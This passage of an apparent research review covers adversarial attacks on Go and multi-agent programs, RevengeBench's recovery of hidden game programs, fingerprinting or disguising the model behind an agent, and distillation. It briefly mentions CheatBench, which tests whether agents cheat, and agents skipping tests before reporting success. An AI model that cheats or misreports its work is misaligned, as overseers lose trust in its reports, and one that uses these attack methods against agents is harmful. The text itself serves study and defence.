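KataGo's developers began a similar defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

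Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. If the flaw came from KataGo's type of network, the new program should not have had it.

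| Target | Defence | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of practice on rings | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000 visits) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of practice on rings | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of practice on rings | 75% | 56% | 9% |
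| KataGo retrained by the researchers | Nine rounds against new attackers | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | Different type of network | – | 78% | 467% |

Each row of the table has a different attacker, so the rising win rates against KataGo do not show that more practice on rings made it weaker. All the attackers used rings, whose differences in size and shape matter little to a human defender. The win rate against the transformer program is high because Tseng and colleagues trained that program only briefly. The original attacker, which had never played that program, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's type of network is not the cause of the weakness and that self-play is a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may never learn to punish certain mistakes.

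The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker with 5% of the target's computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker found a flaw unrelated to rings in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but also did much worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

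Finding a new attack takes much more computing power than blocking a known one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. A developer who wants to remove every weakness in advance has to do both, while an attacker needs to find only one attack that works.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two other approaches. One is to use training methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium policy, as researchers have done approximately for the board game Stratego. The other is to update the target while attackers are still learning to beat it. Libratus did something similar with its overnight repairs. Every attacker described here trained against targets that did not adapt to it during training.

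When Tseng and colleagues published their final version in 2025, none of their defences had withstood newly trained attackers. The latest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to find such weaknesses, a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a program plays badly, without training an opponent. KataGo also remains a standard opponent. In *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat, the agents try to win Go positions against a KataGo network of the same design as the May 2024 version. They get at most eight moves per game, too few to build a ring from scratch, so their results would be weak evidence of whether the flaw remains.

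### Surrogates built from observed play

Some attackers build a copy of the target, called a surrogate policy, and use it to plan an attack. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes two ways to get one. An attacker with access to the target's training environment can train a new agent there and assume it has similar weaknesses. Without that access, the attacker can record what the target saw and did at each step, then train a network to choose the same actions.

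Andam and colleagues used the second method against teams of agents that gather food, move shelves in a warehouse or fight battles in the video game StarCraft. They trained each surrogate on 5,000 steps of play. Every member of a team can supply an example at each step, so a team of four provides up to 20,000 examples. The attacker then calculates small changes to the agents' observations that make the surrogate less likely to choose its best action, and applies them to what the real agents see. The attacker must therefore be able to alter the agents' observations, which an opponent in Go cannot do.

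Their own methods don't use a surrogate. One trains a network to predict what each agent sees from what its teammates see, then alters the observations so that the agents' views conflict. This took as few as 1,000 steps, but the network doesn't predict the agents' actions. In 6 of 10 food-gathering tasks, at least one of the new methods did at least as much damage as the surrogate-based attack.

Andam and colleagues judged the surrogates by how far the teams' scores fell, not by how often the surrogates correctly predicted the agents' actions. So 5,000 steps may be too few to predict what the target will do next.

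## Language models that rewrite a hidden game program from its moves

A network trained on a target's moves can predict the next one without giving the observer a rule to read. A language model can instead write its model of the target as an ordinary computer program, which the observer can inspect, test and correct. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve language models do this when the target is itself a program whose code they cannot see.

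### Seventy-five programs in five games

The targets came from CodeClash, a competition in which language models write programs that play games against each other. Rahmani and colleagues started with about 15,000 program files and removed broken ones and near-duplicates. They kept 40 programs for each of five games, had them play one another, and chose the 15 highest-rated in each game as targets. They left out the weaker programs because many followed trivial rules, such as always folding in poker.

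Besides poker, the games were BattleSnake, in which snakes look for food on a grid; RoboCode, in which robot tanks fight; and Halite and RobotRumble, in which each player commands many pieces at once. The target programs were 29 to 443 lines long.

The observer is a language model that can run commands, edit files and test code. It starts with a simple working program for the game and revises it over five rounds:

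1. The target plays 20 opponents drawn from the other 39 programs, and the observer receives a record of the games.
2. The observer also receives a list of the situations in which its current program would have acted differently from the target.
3. It has 30 steps in which to study the record and edit its program. During these steps it can write up to five probes, each of them an opponent program, and see how the target plays against them.

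Over the five rounds, the observer sees the target play 100 games against other programs and can try up to 25 probes. To probe a situation, the observer has to reach it through play, as in any game, but here there is no penalty for losing to the target.

The record also gives the observer more information than most opponents would reveal. The observer's program has to run on the situations the target faced, so the record must contain what the target could see. In poker, that apparently includes the target's private cards.

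### Scoring a near miss

To score a program, Rahmani and colleagues run it on situations from the target's games and measure how far its actions are from the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In poker, folding when the target doesn't fold, or the reverse, counts as a distance of 1. Otherwise the distance depends on the sizes of the two bets. If a player with S chips bets b of them, the size of the commitment is

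c(b) = ln(1 + b) / ln(1 + S),

and the distance between two bets is the difference between their commitments. Checking and calling both count as a bet of zero.

If the target has 1,000 chips and bets 100, a program that would have bet 90 is at a distance of 0.015. One that would have bet everything is at 0.33, one that would have checked at 0.67, and one that would have folded at 1. A score that counted only exact matches would treat all four as equally wrong, although the first nearly reproduces the target's policy. The logarithm also makes a given difference in chips count for more when the bets are small. Betting 50 instead of 10 is a distance of 0.22, while betting 550 instead of 500 is only 0.014.

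In BattleSnake, the distance is 0 for the same direction and 1 for any other, with no partial credit, because turning left instead of up may be harmless or fatal. The average distance is therefore the share of moves that the program gets wrong. In Halite, the distance is the share of map cells with different commands. In RobotRumble, a robot that takes the right kind of action in the wrong direction counts as half wrong.

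The main result for each target is the share of the initial distance that the observer closed:

1 − (lowest distance in any round) / (distance of the starting program).

If the starting program gets 60% of a snake's moves wrong and the best revision gets 15% wrong, the observer has eliminated 75% of the starting program's errors.

The target always chooses the path through the game, so an observer can't score well by writing a program that steers into easy situations. The score therefore measures how well the program predicts the target's next action, not whether it could replace the target for a whole simulated game, where one wrong move can lead to situations the target would never have reached.

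### Working out a snake's rule

Rahmani and colleagues reproduce GPT-5's notes from one round against a BattleSnake target. They show a sequence much like a laboratory investigation:

1. GPT-5 looked at the full board in each case where its program and the target disagreed.
2. It wrote a probe that always chose among safe moves in the same fixed order. With such a predictable opponent, it was easier to see the target's own preferences.
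3. It sorted the target's moves by position and by where the food was, to test whether the target was heading for food.
4. It found an exception. The target had gone up when a food-chasing rule suggested left.
5. It looked for a situation in which a vertical and a horizontal move would both bring the snake closer to food, to see how the target broke ties.
6. It concluded that the target rules out unsafe moves, then minimises the number of squares to the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves when there is a tie.
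7. It wrote this rule into its program and planned to check it against the next round's games.

The tie-break can account for a large share of the moves. Suppose the nearest food is two columns to the left and two rows up. A snake that prefers vertical moves goes up, up, left, left. A program that has identified the snake's goal but prefers horizontal moves would go left in both of the first two situations, so it gets two of the four moves wrong, which is a distance of 0.5.

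GPT-5's rule fits in one sentence, while the shortest BattleSnake target had 139 lines of code. A short rule can be enough if much of the code handles rare situations or has little effect on the moves.

Revisions could also make a program worse. Depending on the model, the last version was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of targets. These setbacks don't lower the score because it uses the best round, but an observer outside the benchmark could do nearly the same by testing each version on new games and keeping the best.

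### How much the models recovered

When every model had the same simple set of tools, GPT-5 closed the most distance (72%) and the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b closed the least (34%). The table gives the average remaining distance for some of the models. For the baseline in the first row, which involves no learning, Rahmani and colleagues randomly drew five other programs for the same game and kept the one closest to the target.

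| Observer | BattleSnake | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of five existing programs | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort, in Codex | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

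The last row shows the best set-up, in which GPT-5.5 reasoned at length and worked in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. With low reasoning effort and the simple tools, its average distance was 0.15. Switching to Codex reduced it to 0.12, and the extra reasoning reduced it further to 0.08.

In BattleSnake, a distance of 0.13 means that the program predicts 87% of the target's moves, compared with 65% for the baseline. If its errors were independent, it would predict ten moves in a row correctly only about a quarter of the time. Some copies were much better than average. GPT-5.5 at low effort closed at least 99% of the distance for seven of the 75 targets.

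The models did less well on RoboCode, where DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs that were further from the target than the closest of five existing ones. An outsider who already has a collection of programs for a game may do better by choosing among them than by asking a model to write a new one.

GPT-5.5 in the simple set-up cost only $7 to $13 per target, depending on how long it reasoned. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B closed about half the distance for six cents.

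Rahmani and colleagues found no meaningful link between how well a target played and how hard it was to recover (a rank correlation of 0.10). This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference, because all the targets came from the top of the ranking. In BattleSnake, the targets' ratings span only 90 points, so the best should score about 63% against the weakest. The measure of difficulty was also noisy. When Gemma 4 31B attempted every target five times, the same targets were hard each time in poker and BattleSnake, but in the other three games its results varied about as much between attempts at the same target as between targets.

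### What the probes added

Four of the models also tried the task without probes. Rahmani and colleagues report that the models did better with probes in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, although their rounded averages show them doing worse in five. The average gain from probing was only 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, at 0.052, and GPT-5 gained 0.013. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing on average, and in BattleSnake GPT-5.4-mini did much worse with probes (0.32) than without (0.21).

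Differences of this size are hard to separate from chance. In Halite, repeating an attempt on the same target typically changed Gemma's distance by about 0.2, so even an average over 15 targets could shift by about 0.05 if the experiment were rerun.

The quality of the probes may partly explain the difference between models. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided walls and other snakes, so that games would last longer and show the target in more situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Some models also wasted probes on code that didn't run. The gains were probably also small because the observers already saw 20 varied opponents in each round, which left less for a probe to reveal.

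Yin and colleagues found a similar weakness when models investigated hidden circuits and ciphers. Three models did about as well when they received all the answers at the end as when they saw each answer before choosing the next query, so they were evidently not using earlier answers to choose better queries.

Rahmani and colleagues also replaced the game records with written summaries of the target's apparent rules. GPT-5's average distance rose only from 0.15 to 0.17, but GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.23 to 0.35. In Halite, however, all four models did best with summaries, perhaps because a Halite record can list commands for hundreds of cells at a time.

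### What the source code was worth

A close copy does not necessarily help anyone win, so Rahmani and colleagues ran a follow-up tournament. Five language models, acting as challengers, wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets in four of the games. Poker was not among them. Each challenger had five rounds of 30 games in which to improve its program, and saw the results after each round. There were three conditions:

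- The challenger knew only the rules of the game.
- The challenger also had the program that a model had recovered from the target's behaviour.
- The challenger had the target's true source code.

The tournament consisted of 540 runs and about 81,000 games. For all five challengers, the average win rate was highest with the true source code, lower with the recovered program and lowest with neither. The imperfect copy therefore removed some, but not all, of the protection gained by keeping the source code secret.

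Each challenger tended to gain most from having the code against targets it struggled to beat otherwise. This is partly arithmetic, because a challenger that already wins 90% of its games can gain at most 10 percentage points, and an unlucky result without the code makes the gain look bigger. The change over the five rounds is better evidence that weaker challengers benefit more. GPT-5 started with a large advantage from the true source code, but that advantage shrank towards zero as the programs it wrote without the code improved. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast improved very little without the code, so their advantage from having it lasted.

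Hiding the target's code helped it against a strong challenger for roughly the first hundred games. After that, the challenger had learned enough from its own results to do almost as well as if it had read the code. Hiding the code would matter more if the challenger could play only a few games, or only one. Against weaker challengers, it helped for the whole match, unless someone gave them a recovered program.

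For the tournament, Rahmani and colleagues used the five targets in each game that the models had recovered best, so a recovered program would probably be less useful against a typical target. They also told challengers with code to write robust programs rather than exploits that would work only against that exact code. This advice may have reduced the value of the true source, which makes such exploits possible.

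### Shorter records and shorter games

The observers in RevengeBench saw a hundred games, while ROTE, the system by Jha and colleagues that weights many short candidate programs, works from 20 steps. ROTE used language models with 8 to 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and wrote 30 candidates per target. This table compares ROTE with asking such a model directly what the target will do next.

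| Target | What the observer forecasts | Possible actions | ROTE correct | Direct question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hand-written scripts in a grid world | Moves up to ten steps ahead | 6 | 52% | 34% |
| People acting out those scripts | Moves up to ten steps ahead | 6 | 33% | 18% |
| Language-model agents doing household chores in a simulator | Next tool used | 19 | 54% | 33% |

Random guessing among six moves would be right 17% of the time, so asking directly was almost useless for predicting people. Writing programs nearly doubled the accuracy, but two in three predictions were still wrong. The household result is notable because the agents being predicted were language models rather than short scripts. However, ROTE predicted only the type of tool an agent would use, such as one for picking something up, and not the object the agent would use it on.

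A program can also be reused. Jha and colleagues showed ROTE a scripted agent in one grid and then moved the agent to another. The programs from the first grid predicted the agent's moves less accurately in the second, but still more accurately than the other methods did. Once the programs exist, each further forecast takes very little computation, whereas asking the language model directly requires it to generate a new answer every time.

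Rahmani and colleagues compared repeated revision with a method based on ROTE, in which a model wrote five separate programs after one round of observation and kept the one that fitted best. GPT-5's average distance was 0.23 with this method and 0.15 with revision. These results don't settle which approach is better, because ROTE normally uses more candidates and combines their forecasts. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B could not produce valid programs in the single round.

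An observer can avoid invalid code by choosing a strategy from a list instead of writing a program. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a language model reads the history of a repeated game and picks one label for the opponent's strategy from a menu. It then simulates possible replies and plays the best one. This is much simpler than writing a program, but the menu may not include the opponent's actual strategy.

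The game tasks in the benchmark by Yin and colleagues gave observers the least data. A model played one or two practice games of 8 to 15 rounds against a hidden strategy, then a scored game. Its score was a percentage of what the best possible strategy would have earned. Easy opponents followed a fixed strategy, while hard ones changed their play according to what happened in the game.

| Opponents | Practice games | Best model | People |
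|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 79% | 88% |
| Easy | 2 | 83% | 98% |
| Hard | 1 | 35% | 65% |
| Hard | 2 | 52% | 100% |

The people were students of mathematics, physics and computer science. Their perfect score rests on a small sample, because they faced only four of the hard opponents. Still, at both levels, the second practice game helped them more than it helped the best model. The best model scored 93% against an opponent that repeated a cycle of seven moves, a pattern that a single practice game can reveal.

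These scores measure play as well as inference. A model could work out the opponent's rule and still play badly, like the models that correctly predicted rock but didn't play paper. The models in this benchmark are also older than most of those in RevengeBench.

### Targets that did not fight back

Rahmani and colleagues note that their benchmark is limited to fixed target programs that do not learn between games, conceal their strategies or react to being probed. If a target kept learning, each recovered program would become out of date, and a target that recognised a probe could mislead the observer by changing how it played.

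The targets were not deliberately random either. Even a perfect copy of a random target would score poorly on the distance measure, because it would draw its own random numbers.

The score also covers only situations that came up in the games, so a copy could score almost perfectly and still lack a response that, like a combination lock's, occurs only rarely. Reading the source code might reveal such a response at once.

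Language models wrote both the hidden programs and the copies, which probably helped the observers too, because language models are likely to favour similar ways of solving a problem. The Bayesian poker program had the same kind of advantage when it faced opponents drawn from its own prior. Targets written by people, or trained neural networks that no short program describes, might be harder to recover.

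Stronger models have appeared since the tests. GPT-5.5 recovered much more when it had better tools and more time to reason, so newer models can probably reach a distance below 0.08 on such targets.

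## Agents built on known language models

The observers in RevengeBench had to rebuild each target from scratch because they had no access to its code. Many commercial agents take less work to rebuild. The company behind a shopping or coding agent often rents its language model from a developer, or downloads one with published weights, and adds its own software around it. This software, called a harness, gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. An observer who identifies the model can rent or download the same one.

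Predicting an agent built on a known language model means choosing among known types, each of which is a complete working model. The observer can run a copy in private, much as if the developer had released the weights, and can test moves that would be too damaging to use on the real agent, such as defecting to see whether it plays grim trigger. If the model cannot be rented, the observer has to train a copy from its outputs instead.

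### Identifying a model from its replies

Asking a model for its name rarely identifies it. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models ten times each and got the exact name in only 20 of 250 replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini every time. Models can learn such wrong names when developers train them on other models' output.

A model's wrong answer can still help identify it if the answer is consistent. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) noticed that Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi. They collected about 50 queries of this kind, along with harmful requests that models refuse in characteristic words and sentences that mix several languages. They kept the eight that worked best together and trained a small network to identify the model from its replies.

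In tests on 42 model versions, under hidden instructions absent from its training data, the network identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight queries and 90% of the time with three. For models it had not been trained on, with only a stored sample of each model's replies for comparison, its accuracy was 81.2%.

Picking one of 42 candidates takes about 5.4 yes-or-no answers (log₂ 42). LLMmap could come close to identifying the model with three queries because a written reply has far more than two possible values. Shorter replies carry less information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that reads a single token from each reply to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. With about 120 queries, the test's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were both 10.6%.

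Yan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which a website could present to a visiting agent as a check that the visitor is human. When they asked models to choose an African animal from a list of six, GPT-5.6-Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials and Kimi-K2.6 picked the lion in all 20. Gemini-3.7-Flash mostly picked the zebra and never the giraffe. Claude-Sonnet-5 picked the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice. Adding one to every count, so that no choice has probability zero, gives the giraffe a probability of 21/26 for GPT-5.6-Luna, 3/26 for Claude-Sonnet-5 and 1/26 for each of the others. If the four models are equally likely before the question is asked, an agent that answers "giraffe" once has an 81% probability of being built on GPT-5.6-Luna.

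A question's wording strongly affects how well it tells models apart. Four models all chose the lion every time they were asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa, so their answers did not help distinguish them. Yan and colleagues therefore had another language model remove options from each list and keep the changes that separated the models better. On seven test models, this raised the average information in an answer from about 1.2 bits to 1.8, out of the 2.8 needed to tell all seven apart.

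At that rate, three questions might provide the 4.6 bits needed to tell 25 models apart. In practice, the method identified the right model 91.7% of the time with five questions and 99.0% with ten. The questions partly overlap, and some models are nearly alike. Even with ten questions, the method misidentified Grok-4.5 as Grok-4.6 in 6% of trials.

### Identifying a model from what it does

An agent's harness can change or hide its replies. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on 24 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, inside three coding harnesses. LLMmap identified the right model only 45% to 57% of the time.

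LIDAR identifies the model behind an agent from how the agent carries out three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the first run of the tests either goes normally or fails with a temporary error, and the researchers record whether the agent tries again or looks for a cause. Models can reach the same correct fix in different ways. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 read the file again first, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. From six such runs, LIDAR identified the model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports nearly 90% accuracy from coding records alone, compared with 11% for random guessing.

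A website can identify a visiting agent without setting it a task, though this takes longer. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses of 14 models as they looked up facts on Wikipedia or shopped on Amazon. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed or mistaken identifications, was 0.27 after ten events and 0.72 after 100. The pauses between actions were the strongest clue.

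| Study | Candidates | Yes-or-no answers needed (log₂) | What the observer collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | 42 | 5.4 | 8 written replies | 95.3% correct |
| Yan and colleagues | 25 | 4.6 | 10 multiple-choice answers | 99.0% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | 4.6 | 6 coding runs | 91% to 99% correct |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 | 3.8 | 100 browser events | F1 of 0.72 |

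The passive observer in the last row had the shortest list of the four, but it needed far more events and still did worst, because most clicks look alike whichever model makes them.

All four results assume that the true model is on the list. When Wang and colleagues added models that LIDAR had no records of, it wrongly matched 12% to 15% of those models' runs to a model in its records. Keeping the figure that low meant rejecting or misidentifying more than a fifth of the runs by models it did have records of. A provider can also disguise a weaker model by tuning it to imitate another's fingerprint, using a method called GhostPrint that Wang and colleagues cite. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that simply telling an agent to hide its name disguises it less, because its writing still gives useful evidence of its identity.

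### Instructions, fine-tuning, memory and temperature

Knowing the model is not enough to reproduce the agent. The company that builds the agent adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and may train the model further (fine-tuning). It may also change the sampling temperature, which sets how random the output is.

Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, measured how well an outsider can identify a model's configuration from its outputs. They asked 25 models, in 237 configurations, for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at producing random sequences, and their errors differ between configurations. After 32 queries, the method picked the right configuration 77% of the time. In theory, singling out one of 237 equally likely configurations takes about 7.9 yes-or-no answers.

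The method's error rate, as a percentage of the rate expected from random guessing, was 1% for the underlying model, 5% for the temperature, 19% for the numerical precision of the weights, and 25% for the system prompt. Two prompts that gave the model conservative or liberal opinions were among the hardest to recognise, at 57% and 55%. The prompts came from a list of four, but a real company can write any prompt, so an observer would have to guess at plausible instructions and test each guess against the target's behaviour.

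Instructions can change an agent's behaviour considerably without hiding which model it runs on. When Lugoloobi and colleagues prescribed a fixed browsing procedure on a shopping task, the F1 of a classifier trained on ordinary browsing fell from 0.92 to 0.44. A classifier trained on the new behaviour scored 0.96, so the model was as recognisable as before, but a forecast based on its ordinary browsing would often have been wrong.

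Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. LLMmap did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, mainly because it confused that model with a fine-tuned relative. Richardeau and colleagues found that LLMmap also usually failed to distinguish a model from a version whose weights someone had edited to stop it refusing requests. An observer who relied on LLMmap's identification and rented the original model to predict the edited version would wrongly forecast refusals.

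Memory is another hidden input, so a copy needs the target's history as well as its weights. An agent may remember earlier customers whom the observer never saw. Wang and colleagues started every run with no stored memory, so their accuracy figures do not cover agents that remember. The current task can also shift a choice. When Yan and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 to pick a museum exhibit, it most often chose dinosaurs, but when they asked during a flight search, nine of its ten answers were about space.

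The harness also matters. Classifiers that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one browsing harness did little better than chance on another, and training on both brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Multiple-choice answers transferred better between harnesses. Yan and colleagues tested seven models inside four popular agents, using the same reference answers for all four, and got 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. The weakest result was 67.1%, for Claude-Sonnet-5 with ten answers in an agent called OpenClaw. OpenClaw warns its model that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

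If a model gives its options probabilities pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T it gives them probabilities proportional to pᵢ^(1/T). For example, if it chooses between two suppliers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1, these become 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5. An observer who has the right model but wrongly assumes T = 1 will forecast 0.7 instead of 0.84. The more likely supplier is still the same, and the average Brier score rises only from 0.13 to 0.15. For a single choice, a wrong temperature harms the forecast much less than a missing instruction that reverses the preference.

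### One model predicting another

An observer who cannot run the target's model can train a different one to predict it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*, a study of whether language models can introspect. They wanted to know whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence.

The experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a model, Llama 3.1 70B, many short tasks, such as continuing a sentence or a list of animals, and recorded its answers.
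2. They trained it to answer questions about those answers, such as "What would be the second character of your response?"
3. They trained a second model, GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's behaviour.
4. They tested both on kinds of task that neither had seen in training. Neither could reason in writing before answering.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so a lack of general ability does not explain its lower score. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

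More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples and reached only 35.2%.

The models that predicted themselves also estimated probabilities more accurately. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, for example, the second letter of its answer is "a" with probability 0.7. Although the models had been trained only on their single most likely answers, Llama's predictions of itself missed such probabilities by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Predictions by a model trained on another model's behaviour missed by 21.3 points, hardly better than the 23.0 of an untrained model.

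Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that it works out internally what it would answer and then reports the property it was asked about.

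### Whether outsiders are shut out

The gap is good evidence that a model can use information about itself that another model did not pick up from tens of thousands of examples. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could never learn it. Binder and colleagues define introspective knowledge as what a stronger model could not report even with all of the first model's training data. They gave GPT-4o only examples of Llama's behaviour, which they assumed were about as good as that training data. They also trained the outsider in only one way. An observer who could reason at length, or choose which examples to collect, might do better.

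The type of question matters too. The second character of a reply depends on its exact wording, which small details of the weights can change. But GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time when predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", slightly more often than Llama was about itself (74.5%). A rival or safety tester is more likely to care about a broad tendency like this than about the second character of a reply, though one comparison is not enough to show how far the pattern extends.

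The gap hardly matters to an observer who can rent the target's model because, as Binder and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a situation can run it there. Running the model is also much better than asking it to forecast its own behaviour, since even the trained Llama was wrong about half the time. The experiment therefore supports identifying the target's model before spending money on training another to imitate it.

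### Habits in repeated games

Some models have habits simple enough to predict without a copy of the model. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 always defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner had defected once, a policy known as grim trigger. An observer who knows this can predict every move GPT-4 makes after that first defection, and knows to avoid defecting against it.

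Other habits differ from model to model. *FAIRGAME* (2025) describes repeated games of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one. By the last rounds, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, while copies of Llama 3.1 405B were still largely uncoordinated. Llama's final scores also varied much more between games than Claude's or GPT-4o's, so a single forecast would fit Llama less well. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went on in a prisoner's dilemma between computer attackers and defenders. Other models changed more erratically from one round to the next.

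All of these models are old, and their successors may behave differently, so an observer should treat such findings as hints about what to test. An observer with access to the current model can easily replay the game a few hundred times. The larger risk is that the target's owner has told it to forgive a first defection, or to bargain harder than the model would by itself.

### From single answers to long tasks

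Most of these measurements concern one answer at a time. In the studies of coding and browsing agents, Wang, Lugoloobi and their colleagues recorded long sequences of actions, but they used them to identify the model. They did not test whether a copy run alongside the target took the same steps.

Even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the target if both make random choices. Suppose that at each step an agent takes the more likely of two actions with probability 0.9. Two independent runs would agree on a given step with probability 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), but would agree on all of the first 20 steps only about 2% of the time. An observer who sees each action as it happens can do much better by adding it to the copy's history and predicting only the next action. These predictions would still be right 90% of the time at step 20. However, the observer must also see what the agent sees, including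 search results and error messages, and outsiders often cannot.

Binder and colleagues found that models struggle to predict even their own long outputs. When asked how long their reply would be, or what they would call the main character of a story, their trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer. Jha and colleagues forecast the steps of agents doing household chores, but their method, ROTE, used programs written from the agents' past actions rather than running the agents' own model.

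The outcome of a long task may be easier to predict than the steps the agent takes, because many sequences of edits end in the same working program. An observer may also care about only one decision along the way, such as whether the agent runs the tests before it reports success. Three harnesses in the coding study are open source, so anyone can build a copy of the agent by running a rented model inside one of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observer could use 100 runs to estimate the rate at which the copy skips the tests, to within 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. The estimate would apply to the target agent only if its owner had not added an instruction to test everything.

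## Large-scale distillation of commercial language models

An observer can rent the model behind an agent only while the developer offers it, and the developer can record every test. To get a private, permanent copy, the observer has to train another model on the original's replies. In 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese competitors of doing this on a very large scale to reproduce their models' abilities. Predicting the original requires a copy that also shares its preferences and mistakes, which this training does not always produce.

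### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, this can transfer skills with little loss of performance. The procedure is simple:

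1. The observer collects prompts that cover the behaviour of interest.
2. The teacher answers them, and the observer stores each prompt with its reply.
3. The observer may throw some replies away, for example those with wrong answers.
4. The student, which can already write, reads each prompt and gives a probability to every token in the teacher's reply. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise these probabilities.
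5. The observer tests the student on prompts kept out of the training.

For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the student's total log loss

−Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Suppose the teacher, when asked how to get from London to Paris, recommends the train 70% of the time and a flight 30% of the time. Over many replies, the student's average loss is lowest (0.61) when it gives the train a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. So in principle, distillation on unfiltered replies can reproduce the teacher's whole policy, including its randomness.

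Many commercial models write out private reasoning before they answer, and this text is especially useful for training a student model. The teacher model's choice among four options gives the student at most two bits of information, and the student can often reach the right option by a bad method. A thousand tokens of reasoning show which method the teacher used, what it checked and where it revised a conclusion, and the student learns from every token.

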